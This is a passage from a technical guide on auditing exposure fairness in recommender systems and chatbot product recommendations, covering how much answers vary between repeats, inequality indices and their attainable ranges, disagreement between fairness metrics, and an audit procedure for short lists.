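DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists of drills. The 1,200 placements were therefore the same five brands repeated 240 times, and Craftsman and Black+Decker, both large brands, got none. This is a real example of the problem in the case where every user gets the same three items.

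The result was very precise but applied to one wording, and repeating the same question could not have revealed how much the wording mattered. When the researchers instead used 20 different descriptions of a shopper's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists. L.L.Bean, which had also been absent, appeared in 5% of lists of hiking jackets. With phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%.

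Answers from consumer AI products can be much less stable. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions that people had put to chatbots and asked each one three times. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products in both divided by the number in either. The overlap between repeated answers averaged 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for the AI Overviews in Google's search results. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. ChatGPT's repeated answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's.

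The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the study counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. The results probably also differ from those for the drills partly because Malthouse and colleagues asked for brands and turned off web search, while the consumer versions named particular product models and could search. Auditors often use the programming interface (API) because it is easier to automate, but it may not represent what consumers see. When asked the same question at almost the same moment, ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12% of the web domains they cited.

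A selection rate can be measured over many answers even when a single list is close to meaningless. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes tests by the marketing research firm SparkToro, which collected 2,961 answers and found that ChatGPT and Google's AI search returned the same set of brands less than 1% of the time. But when 142 people wrote their own requests for headphones, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers.

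The number of repeats needed depends on the comparison. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) simulates an audit that asks one model two versions of a question and compares how many brands it names in response to each. With five answers to each version, the audit detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time. It needed 15 to 25 answers to reach 80%.

For comparisons across many questions, Żatuchin uses a reliability score, the fraction of the variation in average results that comes from real differences between questions rather than from random variation between answers. A score of 0.8 requires:

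repeats = 4 × variance between answers to the same question ÷ variance between questions

For 250 very different questions, five repeats gave a score of 0.96, and one or two would have been enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, five repeats gave only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. An auditor therefore needs a pilot study before choosing how many repeats to run. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers after finding that they came from artificial test data. Żatuchin also has ties to a company that sells such audits. The scores describe how many brands an answer names, not which groups the brands belong to, so the numbers do not transfer directly to an audit of disparate exposure.

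For a fixed number of answers, using more wordings usually gives a more precise estimate than repeating each wording more often. Suppose a brand appears in 60% of answers to half of all possible wordings and never in answers to the other half. If an auditor collects 240 answers, asking 240 wordings once each gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, while asking 20 wordings 12 times each gives 7.

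*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) split its repeated answers into two sets and found that the shares of 50 brands in one set correlated with their shares in the other at 0.998. Both sets came from the same questions, so the correlation shows that the repeats agree, but not that other questions would give the same shares. Splitting or resampling the questions would test that.

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) comes closest to a full audit. Its eligible pool is a census of 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in two areas of Bali. Four chatbots answered 96 questions several times over a week, giving 2,208 answers and 9,791 recommendations. They never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Chance can't explain this, because 9,791 recommendations spread evenly at random would have missed only about 13%. The paper discloses that the company that funded and carried out the study has a commercial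 interest in the subject.

Rewording a question changed the answers more than repeating it did, though only slightly for Claude. For Perplexity, the average overlap was 0.40 between repeats and 0.19 between rewordings. Answers collected two weeks later differed from the originals about as much as same-week repeats did from one another, so most of the variation was random rather than caused by changes in the systems. To estimate which kinds of venue the chatbots favoured, Pitenin grouped the errors by venue and separately resampled the question templates. These steps correspond to resampling by provider and by user in an ordinary recommender.

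Few of these studies concern social groups. One that does, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), examined gender, race and country in chatbots' recommendations of scholars and their papers. It asked for 50 names or papers at a time and repeated each experiment three times, at different hours of the day. Lists of 50 contain many more placements than lists of three, but three repeats reveal little about any individual scholar. Someone with a 30% chance of appearing in each list would be absent from all three about a third of the time.

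Auditors who supply the candidates themselves should also shuffle them between repeats. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models ranked listed products in 14,395 trials. A product's position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in its rank, compared with 1.2% for its brand. If one group's products always came first in the list, an auditor could mistake the effect of position for a disparity between groups, and more repeats would only make that error look more certain.

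Repeating the measurement doesn't remove mistakes in identifying providers, just as it doesn't correct wrong group labels. Early in the Bali study, venues listed on the location service Foursquare seemed to have 1.7 times higher odds of being recommended than unlisted venues. But the software that matched names in the answers to venues in the census had made more mistakes with unlisted venues. After Pitenin corrected the matching, the estimate fell to 0.84, indistinguishable from no effect.

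## Measuring concentration across items and providers

A platform that doesn't know which sellers belong to group B can still measure how unequally it spreads exposure over all its sellers, as economists do with incomes. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), most of them at Twitter, recommend this approach in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*. Platforms often lack demographic labels, and inferring them introduces new errors. A feed can also combine the output of many models, so testing one model may reveal little about each author's total exposure.

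### Five indices

In these formulas, x is the number of placements an item has, n is the number of items, and p is an item's share of all placements.

Gini coefficient = average difference between two items' placements ÷ (2 × average placements per item)

Jain's index = (sum of x)² ÷ (n × sum of x²)

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln n

fraction of satisfied items = number of items with at least the average number of placements, rounded down ÷ n

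top-1% share = placements of the most-shown 1% of items ÷ all placements

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item has the same number of placements and approaches 1 when one item has them all. Jain's index, which comes from research on computer networks, is instead highest, at 1, when placements are equal. If 60% of items share the placements equally and the rest get none, Jain's index is 0.6. Normalized entropy is also highest, at 1, when placements are equal.

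The table gives the indices for five versions of the shop. "B at 15%" gives B its actual 450 placements and divides each group's placements equally among its items, apart from rounding. "No B" divides all placements equally among A's items. "Bestsellers" gives ten items 150 placements each and divides the rest equally among the other 90.

| | All equal | B at 15% | No B | Bestsellers | Same three items for everyone |
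|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Satisfied items | 100% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 3% |
| Top-1% share | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 5% | 33% |

A shop that gives B 15% of placements fails the four-fifths rule, yet its Gini coefficient is close to that of perfect equality. Even a shop that never shows B items has half the Gini coefficient of the shop with bestsellers, which may treat the two groups identically. The fraction of satisfied items falls sharply when B gets too little, because every B item drops below the average of 30 placements, but the fraction is the same whether each B item gets 22 placements or none.

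A measure of concentration has to include the items that nobody saw. If everyone sees the same three items from a catalogue of 100, the Gini coefficient is 0.97 over the whole catalogue but 0 over the three items that appeared. Outside auditors often have data only on the items that appeared. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of Twitter/X before that year's American presidential election, calculates the Gini coefficient for authors in the timelines of its monitoring accounts, so the result leaves out authors who never reached those timelines.

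Results for items and providers can also differ. Suppose one seller owns 50 of the shop's 100 items, 50 other sellers own one each, and every item has 30 placements. The Gini coefficient is 0 for items and 0.48 for sellers' total placements. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) therefore measures concentration separately for posts and for their creators. An auditor who thinks a large catalogue deserves more exposure can instead use each seller's average placements per item, which lowers the sellers' Gini coefficient to 0.

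### Fewer placements than items

The shop can reach perfect equality because 3,000 placements divide evenly among 100 items. If it had 30,000 items, at least 27,000 would get no placements, and the fairest option would be to show 3,000 different items once each.

The Gini coefficient can't be lower than the fraction of items without placements. Items here have 0.1 placements each on average, so at least 90% have none and the coefficient can't fall below 0.9. It equals 0.9 in the fairest case, where no item has more than one placement. If an auditor then picks two items at random, with repeats allowed, there is an 18% chance that exactly one has a placement, so the average difference is 0.18. Dividing this by twice the average number of placements gives 0.18 ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 0.9.

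The square of a whole number is never smaller than the number itself, so the sum of the squares is at least 3,000. Jain's index therefore can't exceed 3,000² ÷ (30,000 × 3,000), or 0.1.

An item counts as satisfied if it has at least the average number of placements, rounded down. The average is 0.1, which rounds down to zero. Every item has at least zero placements, so the fraction of satisfied items is 1 no matter which items are recommended.

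| | Fairest possible | Same three items for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| Jain's index | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Satisfied items | 100% | 100% |
| Top-1% share | 10% | 100% |

The best Gini coefficient this shop can get is 0.9, but a reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1 would take that as evidence of extreme favouritism. This problem is common with short lists, because the number of placements is the number of users multiplied by the list length.

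The same problem arises on a smaller scale when placements outnumber items but don't divide evenly among them. If the original shop audits only 50 users, it has 150 placements for 100 items. In the most even split, half the items appear once and half twice, so the Gini coefficient can't fall below 0.17 and Jain's index can't exceed 0.9. Chance also raises apparent inequality in small audits, as it does when an auditor summarises gaps across several groups.

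### Rescaling to the attainable range

Rampisela and colleagues derive the attainable limits of these indices (apart from the top-1% share, which they don't study) and rescale each one to fit. For the Gini coefficient:

corrected Gini = (measured Gini − lowest attainable) ÷ (highest attainable − lowest attainable)

The highest possible value is 1 − k/n, which occurs when every user sees the same k items. If there are fewer placements than items, the lowest possible value is 1 − m/n, where m is the number of placements.

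Rescaling gives the indices the same endpoints but does not make the values in between comparable. Suppose the shop with 30,000 items shows 1,500 of them twice each. Its Gini coefficient is 0.95, about halfway between 0.9 and 0.9999, so the corrected value is 0.50. Jain's index is 0.05, which also becomes 0.50. But the corrected entropy is 0.90, where 1 is the fairest.

The entropy calculation needs a second correction, because software that applies the formula literally takes the logarithm of zero for any item with no placements. Rampisela and colleagues avoid this by summing over only the items that appeared.

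They could not remove some other limits. The fraction of satisfied items can't be corrected for scarce placements, because changing the threshold would create a different measure. The Gini coefficient has no general correction when it weights positions by attention and placements outnumber items, because nobody has a formula for the fairest arrangement. For example, if two users each see all three items in a catalogue, every item appears twice, but with logarithmic weights no arrangement gives the items equal attention, and the coefficient can't fall below 0.037.

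Another measure compares only items that resemble each other, so its result depends on how the software represents similarity. Two other measures compare each item's exposure with the exposure it would get from random recommendations. Their exact limits are unknown, and one of them gives every recommender the same score when each user gets a single list.

The corrections also assume that any item can be recommended to any user. If the platform leaves out items that users already own, or if its first stage passes on an uneven candidate set, even the corrected limits may be unattainable.

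Rampisela and colleagues applied the measures to seven recommenders on six datasets covering music, films, books and three categories of Amazon products. This table gives corrected results for three of the recommenders on the music data, with lists of ten items. One recommends the most popular items, while BPR and MultiVAE learn from users' past behaviour.

| | Most popular | BPR | MultiVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
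| Ranking quality (NDCG) | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gini coefficient | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Jain's index | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Satisfied items | 1% | 17% | 23% |

MultiVAE spread exposure more evenly than BPR with almost no loss of quality. But how equal its exposure looks in absolute terms depends on the index, since it scores 0.13 on Jain's index and 0.76 on entropy. Uncorrected entropy produced no score for any recommender on any dataset, because every recommender left some items out.

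For lists of ten, the corrections changed the other scores very little. The music data had 1,859 users and 2,823 items, so lists of ten gave 18,590 placements. If each user had seen only one item, the Gini coefficient could not have fallen below 0.34, and 100% of items would have counted as satisfied under every recommender. Rampisela and colleagues tested list lengths from 1 to 20 and found that the original measures' problems were worst on the shortest lists. The attainable limits don't always improve as lists get longer. On the music data, the highest possible Jain's index was slightly lower for lists of five than for lists of three, because of the placements left over after dividing them equally among items.

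Another experiment tested how strict the measures are. A thousand simulated users started with the same ten items out of 10,000, and the researchers replaced these one position at a time with items that only one user saw. After nine of the ten positions had been replaced, entropy and the fraction of satisfied items had reached 0.9. Jain's index was still close to 0, because the one remaining shared item had 1,000 placements, and the square of that number makes up nearly all of the sum of squares in the index's denominator.

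Rampisela and colleagues advise using the original measures only to rank systems, and the corrected ones to judge how close a system is to its attainable limits. They also warn against calling a system fair or unfair based on one absolute score. For lists of one to five items, an auditor should publish the attainable range next to the measured value.

### Concentration on Twitter

Lazovich and colleagues applied inequality indices to more than 100 million authors who posted on Twitter in August 2021. They counted likes, retweets, replies, quote tweets, clicks on the author's profile, and impressions, defined as at least half of a post being on a reader's screen for at least half a second. For each measure, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total.

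They then separated impressions by why Twitter showed the post. Impressions were most evenly distributed for posts from accounts the reader followed. They were less evenly distributed for posts from other accounts, which Twitter suggested because a friend had liked them or because of shared interests. This is probably because each new follower can also lead Twitter to suggest an author's posts to that follower's own followers, so impressions from suggestions can grow faster than the author's following.

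The researchers compared authors with similar numbers of followers. Suggestions were much more unequal than followed posts among authors with few followers, but about equally unequal among those with the most. The researchers interpret this as evidence that suggestions include only a small fraction of little-known authors.

Scarce impressions may explain part of this result. Authors generally got fewer impressions from suggestions than from followers, and the researchers did not rescale the Gini coefficient to its attainable range. If a set of authors averages 0.1 suggested impressions each, the coefficient is at least 0.9 however the algorithm distributes them. The researchers also say they could not separate the algorithm's effect from that of the follower network.

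They rated the top-1% share as the most useful index overall. It distinguished well between kinds of engagement, and a statement such as "the top 1% of authors get 95% of all impressions" needs no explanation. Indices that compare the top 20% of authors with the bottom 20% often failed because the bottom 20% had nothing. The top-1% share works less well in a small catalogue, since in a shop with 100 items it describes only the bestseller.

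### Does concentration track gaps between groups?

Lazovich and colleagues state that these indices can't replace comparisons between groups. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with an example of six people in two groups. Swapping two people's amounts leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.25 but removes the gap between the groups. Transfers within each group reduce the coefficient to 0.21 without changing the gap.

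To find out how often the two move together in practice, they used Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to American voter records. They studied 269 million posts from about 174,600 people who posted at least once in every month of 2021. For each day, they calculated the Gini coefficient of likes and retweets per author, along with two measures of the gaps between groups:

average gap = average distance between each group's mean engagement and the average of the group means

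worst-case gap = 1 − lowest group mean ÷ highest group mean

The table gives the correlation between the daily Gini coefficient and each gap. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the days by either measure gives the same order.

| Groups | Average gap | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Political affiliation | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The top-1% share gave almost identical correlations. For groups defined by two attributes, the correlation with the average gap ranged from 0.38 for age and political affiliation to 0.78 for race and political affiliation. For the worst-case gap, it was never above 0.33. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that concentration is a potentially useful proxy for average gaps when labels are missing. They also say that concentration doesn't correlate with political differences, but their figures support this only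 for the worst-case gap.

The higher correlations may overstate the connection. The average gap is measured in likes and retweets, so it doubles if all engagement doubles, while the Gini coefficient stays the same. A viral post can raise total engagement, the Gini coefficient and the mean for its author's group on the same day, which would produce a correlation even if Twitter treated every group alike. The worst-case gap is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on total engagement, and its correlations are weaker.

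The comparison is also between days rather than algorithms, and likes and retweets depend on readers' choices as well as on what Twitter showed them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could establish whether reducing concentration reduces gaps between groups. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues also found a positive correlation between overall inequality and inequity when they studied PageRank and Who-to-Follow, an algorithm for suggesting accounts, in simulated social networks (*Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, 2022).

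A platform without labels can reasonably investigate when concentration rises. But a low or falling figure is not evidence that groups receive equal exposure, as in the example of the shop that never shows B.

### The generalized entropy index

When some labels are available, the generalized entropy index (GEI) can split total inequality into differences between groups and differences within them. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) proposed using this family of indices from economics to measure the fairness of algorithms. If s is a provider's exposure divided by the average exposure of all providers, then:

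GEI(α) = (average of s^α − 1) ÷ (α × (α − 1))

GEI(1) = average of s × ln s

GEI(0) = average of −ln s

The first formula applies when α is neither 0 nor 1. An index value of zero means equality, and higher values mean more inequality. When α is 2, the index equals half of (1 ÷ Jain's index − 1). Low values of α give more weight to providers with very little exposure, and high values give more weight to those with a great deal.

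The next table treats each item in the shop as a provider. It compares the ten-bestseller version to one in which 40 items have one placement each and the other 60 share the remaining placements equally.

| | Ten bestsellers | 40 nearly invisible items |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GEI(0) | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| GEI(2) | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The Gini coefficient barely distinguishes the two shops. Someone who worries about items that hardly anyone sees would prefer the shop with bestsellers, and someone who worries about a few items dominating would prefer the other shop. Index values can only be compared if they use the same α, because the scale of the index changes with α.

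For any α, total inequality is the exact sum of two parts:

total GEI = between-group part + within-group part

To get the between-group part, the auditor replaces each provider's exposure with the average for its group and recalculates the index. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the index inside each group:

weight = group's share of providers × (group's average exposure ÷ overall average)^α

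Suppose the shop never shows 20 of its 100 items and divides the placements equally among the other 80. GEI(2) is 0.125 whichever items the shop leaves out. If the omitted items are B's 20, all of this inequality is between groups. If they are 16 of A's and 4 of B's, the groups have equal averages and all of it is within groups.

The between-group part can be small even when the disparity is not. B's 450 placements produce a between-group part of 0.008 at α = 2. If the shop also has ten bestsellers, this part is less than 1% of the total, although B's items appear 29% less often than A's.

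### Equal totals with different structures

Li and colleagues used this index to compare eight methods for making exposure fairer. Their data covered games and their publishers on Steam, video games and their brands on Amazon, and beers and their breweries on the review site BeerAdvocate. They gave each user a list of 20 items, weighted positions logarithmically, and used each provider's average exposure per item. To compare the methods on equal terms, they tuned each one to keep about 90% of the original recommender's ranking quality.

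Some methods stayed ahead at every α, but the order of others depended on α. FairRec and ElasticRank both reorder finished lists. On BeerAdvocate, with one of the two underlying recommenders, FairRec had the lowest inequality at α = 0 (0.89, against 1.22 for ElasticRank) and α = 0.5, while ElasticRank had the lowest at α = 1 and α = 2 (1.56, against 1.95 for FairRec at α = 2). FairRec did better than ElasticRank on the Gini coefficient but worse on unscaled entropy.

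To check that such reversals weren't due to chance in training, Li and colleagues examined 12 pairs of methods on Steam over five runs. Seven pairs reversed in every run, four reversed in four runs, and one reversed in only one run.

Those 12 reversals compare α = 2 with α = 0, where the formula takes the logarithm of each provider's exposure. That logarithm is undefined for providers with no exposure, so Li and colleagues add a trillionth of the average exposure to every provider. Steam has 42 providers in their data, so each one with no exposure adds about 0.66 to the total. In one run, the original recommender gave 23 providers no exposure, which accounts for about 15.1 of its score of 15.4.

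Changing the constant can change the order of methods. With a constant of one trillionth, FOCF scored 1.77 and looked fairer than PMMF, which scored 1.96. With one billionth, PMMF's score fell to 1.63 while FOCF's stayed the same, so PMMF looked fairer. FOCF had left out no providers and PMMF had left out two, and these counts are easier to interpret than either score. The reversal on BeerAdvocate is more convincing because it also appears at α = 0.5, where the constant has almost no influence.

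Splitting inequality into within-group and between-group parts revealed differences between methods that the totals did not show. On the Amazon data at α = 0, CPFair and PMMF had fairly similar totals (0.35 and 0.30). When the researchers grouped brands by catalogue size, most of CPFair's remaining inequality was within groups, while PMMF's was more evenly divided between the two parts. A platform using PMMF would therefore have more reason to look for a disadvantage linked to catalogue size.

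How much inequality falls within or between groups depends on how providers are grouped. On Steam, inequality was mostly within groups when Li and colleagues grouped publishers by catalogue size, but the between-group share was much larger when they grouped them by past interactions per item. Neither grouping is demographic, so the study doesn't test whether splitting inequality this way detects gaps by gender or race. The researchers also merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one, which combined 614 breweries on BeerAdvocate. This hides any differences among the providers most likely to get no exposure.

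Exposure can be spread more evenly across items with lists of 20 than with lists of three. In the shop with 30,000 items and 3,000 placements, GEI(2) can't fall below 4.5, because at least nine tenths of the items get no placement. Suppose 6,000 of the items belong to B and the shop shows 3,000 different items, all from A. GEI(2) is then 4.5 and the Gini coefficient is 0.9, both the lowest possible values. The between-group part of GEI(2) is 0.125, so the complete exclusion of B accounts for less than 3% of the measured inequality.

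## How far the metrics agree, and which to report

An auditor who applies several fairness metrics to the same lists can reach different conclusions about, for example, which of two recommenders treats group B better. Researchers have compared the metrics systematically, but mostly on lists of ten or more items.

### Comparisons on the same data

Raj and Ekstrand ran four experiments. One compared four book recommenders on GoodReads data, with 5,000 users and books grouped by the author's gender. Books by women made up about 8% of the catalogue. The other three experiments used search systems submitted to the TREC Fair Ranking Track, one with 14 systems from 2019 and two with 23 and 5 systems from 2020. Those systems rank scholarly articles, which were grouped by the economic development of their authors' countries.

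Raj and Ekstrand tested whether metrics agreed by comparing how each metric ordered the systems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They found no consensus, and metrics that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss and AWRF with a target of equal exposure, which correlated positively in all four experiments. They did not include the prefix metrics in the comparison.

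A later version of the study, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), again found frequent disagreement, but the most consistent pair was now AWRF and the score based on the FA\*IR test. When Raj and Ekstrand changed the length of the list, it affected the ratio-based metrics and the FA\*IR score on the book data, but no metric on the TREC data. Changing the probability that a user stops reading affected almost every metric.

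*A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six metrics on systems that recommend bundles, such as playlists or outfits. It tested four recommenders on three datasets, measured accuracy on the top 20 bundles, and used geometric weights with a patience of 0.5. The two groups were popular and unpopular products. The study calculated fairness once for the bundles and once for the items inside them, dividing each bundle's exposure equally among its items.

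The table gives two of the metrics for the book-list dataset. Disparity is the sum of the groups' squared exposures, and the log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the popular group's average exposure to the unpopular group's. Lower values are fairer in every column.

| Recommender | Bundles: disparity | Bundles: log ratio | Items: disparity | Items: log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCBR | 0.556 | 5.444 | 0.585 | 4.025 |
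| EBRec | 0.565 | 5.504 | 0.577 | 4.074 |
| BunCa | 0.606 | 5.743 | 0.571 | 4.111 |
| MultiCBR | 0.660 | 6.024 | 0.564 | 4.152 |

The two metrics rank the recommenders in the same order for bundles but in exactly opposite orders for items. The same happens in the other two datasets.

Disparity is lowest when the two groups have equal total exposure, while the log ratio is zero when they have equal average exposure per product. The scores imply that popular bundles held 67% to 78% of all exposure, so taking some away improved both metrics. Popular items held only about 30% of the exposure, but they were so few that the average popular item got around 60 times as much as the average unpopular one. Taking exposure from popular items therefore improved the log ratio by making the averages more equal, but worsened disparity by making the totals less equal.

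The same conflict would arise in the shop. If B's share of placements rose from 15% to 40%, disparity would improve from 0.745 to 0.52, but the average B item would then appear 2.7 times as often as the average A item. Raj and Ekstrand recommend the disparity measure for testing parity over many lists because it handles several groups and uncertain labels. When groups differ in size, an auditor should use it only if the goal is equal totals.

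### When the metrics ought to agree

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Measuring Group Advantage*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the three prefix metrics and an exposure metric improve and worsen together, so optimising one optimises them all. Those four metrics and a pairwise metric also agree on which ranking is fairest. The main assumption is that a disadvantaged group's share of the positions never falls going down the ranking.

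The comparison used random rankings in which the protected group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the candidates, averaging ten runs per setting. Most of the metrics followed similar curves, but they differed in how severe they made a disparity look. When a small minority was at a total disadvantage, the pairwise metric gave the maximum unfairness score of 1, while several others gave about 0.5. Skew@k followed a different pattern because it is negative when a group is under-represented, so its lowest value doesn't mean parity.

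The shop doesn't meet the main assumption. B has 5% of first places, 10% of second places and 30% of third places. If its share never fell after that, a full ranking of the 100 items would need at least 29 B items below third place, but B has only 20 items in total. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the metrics agree about the shop.

Kuhlman and colleagues offer a statistical test of the assumption. It fits the closest curve that only rises or only falls, then checks whether the observed shares differ significantly from that curve. They tried it on American football rankings, in which about 90 experts listed their top ten quarterbacks each week. The groups were the sport's two conferences. The data passed the test in ten of the 15 weeks, but a small sample can pass because it has too little data to reveal a departure from the curve.

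They recommend the pairwise metric for measuring a disparity, especially against a minority. It counts how often an item from one group ranks above an item from the other. The metric makes sense for a complete ranking but can be badly wrong for a short list. Suppose the shop always ranks three A items first, then all 20 B items, then the other 77 A items. The B item ranks higher in 96% of the pairs, so the metric indicates a large advantage for B, but users who see only the first three items never see a B item.

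In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022), Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues checked 11 metrics against 13 desirable properties. In one test, they put a group that made up 30% of candidates entirely at the top or entirely at the bottom, and varied the length of the ranking from 20 to 500. The scores for these extreme rankings changed with length for every metric they plotted. In a second test, the scores also changed with the group's share of the candidates. Scores from rankings with different lengths or group shares are therefore hardly comparable.

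For example, if a ranking of ten items puts both of its B items last, its exposure ratio is 0.60 with logarithmic weights. If a ranking of 100 puts all 20 of its B items last, its ratio is 0.69. B's position is as bad as possible in both, but the longer ranking looks fairer.

Schumacher and colleagues also found that AWRF can give a fairer score to a ranking that places a minority's item lower. When a group makes up 10% of the population, AWRF rates a list of two as fairer if the group's only item is second than if it is first. The exposure ratio avoids this fault, but averaging it across lists can show a disparity when groups have equal chances. If a list of two holds one item from each group in random order, the ratio is 1.58 half the time and 0.63 the other half, which averages 1.11. Auditors should therefore add up each group's exposure over all lists before dividing.

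### Standards, attention or chance

Raj and Ekstrand say they don't yet know which design choices cause the disagreements they found. An auditor can often find out by changing one choice at a time. If two metrics agree once they have the same target, they disagreed because they applied different standards of fairness. If they agree once they have the same position weights, they disagreed because they modeled attention differently. If the order of the systems keeps changing when the auditor resamples the data, the difference between the systems is too small to measure.

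The bundle study has examples of the first and third causes. Disparity and the log ratio gave opposite orders for items because they use different standards, so more data would not reconcile them. On the playlist data, all four recommenders scored 0.035 on expected exposure loss for items, so any order based on further decimal places would need an interval to support it.

When only a few systems are compared, two metrics are more likely to rank them similarly by chance. Four recommenders can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated metrics have a one-in-six chance of producing rankings that are identical or differ only by one swap of neighbours. A strong correlation on the GoodReads data alone is therefore weak evidence that two metrics agree.

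The new recommender that the shop considered earlier is an example of the second cause. It is worse for B with equal weights but better with a patience of 0.5, and both results use the same standard and the same counts. Chance is also an unlikely explanation if the shop tests each system on 1,000 separate users and no list holds more than one B item, because the difference between the systems is then 4.6 standard errors with equal weights and 3.6 with a patience of 0.5. The shop has to find out how its users read the list before it can choose.

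### One metric or several?

A single agreed metric would make platforms easier to compare and stop them from choosing the most flattering result. Depending on the metric it chose, the shop in the last example could truthfully say that its new recommender improves B's exposure or, if it preferred to keep the old one, that the new one reduces it. In *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues complain that researchers often use different metrics for the same purpose, which holds back progress, and describe the dozens of existing metrics as largely redundant or incompatible.

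Fairness has more than one meaning, which is a reason to report several metrics. Raj and Ekstrand call it a contested concept with no single goal, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their results that evaluations need several metrics. A single metric can also miss a whole kind of unfairness. Rampisela tested whether measures of fairness between individual users could replace measures of fairness between groups of users, requiring a Kendall's tau above 0.9. No measure met that threshold consistently, and the closest match had tau values between 0.71 and 0.79.

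Publishing many metrics without ranking them in importance doesn't prevent selective reporting, because the most favorable one can still be quoted in a press release. It is better for the auditor to choose one main measure before seeing the results and publish a fixed set of others beside it. Amigó and colleagues suggest a framework for making this choice, based on who should benefit, whether the benefit is exposure or usefulness, how finely to divide the groups, how the interface displays items, and which standard of fairness applies. Readers shouldn't expect two audits to agree if they differ on these points.

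### A procedure for short lists

1. Choose the groups, the eligible pool, the target share and the main measure before looking at the results. The ratio of pooled selection rates is a good default, because list length cancels out and it needs no attention model.
2. Publish the number of lists and each group's placements in each position.
3. Give the ratio an interval. Resample users for a conclusion about the current catalogue, and resample providers as well for a conclusion about others like them.
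4. Calculate the exposure ratio under two attention models, one steeper than the other. If the platform has shuffled some lists, estimate one of the models from those clicks. When the two results point in different directions, publish both instead of averaging them.
5. Put the attainable range beside every index, calculated for the audit's own numbers of items, lists and places.
6. Add a measure of concentration and the number of items that never appeared. As Li and colleagues point out, a comparison between groups can't show how much unfairness remains within them.

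### What to avoid at one, three and ten places

| List length | Avoid | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaps, AWRF or NDKL averaged over single lists | Never showing a minority group gives the best score |
| 1 | Ratios calculated for each list | Every value is zero or undefined |
| 3 | AWRF or NDKL averaged over single lists | A shop that under-represents B can beat a proportional one |
| 3 | The FA\*IR test on single lists | No list can fail unless the target is above about 54% |
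| 3 | Pairwise comparisons over the full ranking | Most pairs involve items that users never see |
| 10 | Prefix metrics with checkpoints at 10, 20 and so on | Order within the list makes no difference |
| 10 | The FA\*IR test on single lists | A group with a 20% target can be absent and still pass |
| 10 | Average gaps for groups with targets below 5% | Never showing the group gives the best score |

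With one place, every attention model gives the same ratio, so the fourth step of the procedure is unnecessary.

Prefix metrics are undefined for lists of one or three places, and a list of ten has only one checkpoint, at its end. If the auditor also takes the target from the list itself, as Yang and Stoyanovich did with whole rankings, the group's share at that checkpoint always equals the target, and the score is zero divided by zero. These metrics are still used where a method ranks every candidate. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) uses one to give fairer rankings more influence when combining many simulated rankings of the same candidates.

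Lists of ten are long enough for AWRF to be informative about groups of moderate size. The pooled ratio works at all three lengths, provided the audit covers enough lists and the larger group has some placements.

### The completed report

To turn the running example into an audit report, suppose B consists of sellers from one region, each seller lists one item, and no list contained more than one B item. Ten bestsellers, nine from A and one from B, had 150 placements each, and the other items in each group had nearly equal shares of that group's remaining placements. The two-stage figures come from the earlier example.

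| Part of the audit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lists | 1,000 users, one list of 3 each, 3,000 placements |
| Groups | Seller's region, from registration records, with no labels missing |
| Eligible pool | All 100 items: 80 from A, 20 from B |
| Target for B | 20% of placements (its catalogue share), or 600 |
| B's placements | 50 first, 100 second, 300 third; 450 in total |
| A's placements | 950 first, 900 second, 700 third; 2,550 in total |
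| Items never shown | None |
| Candidate sets | 32 items from A and 4 from B on average |
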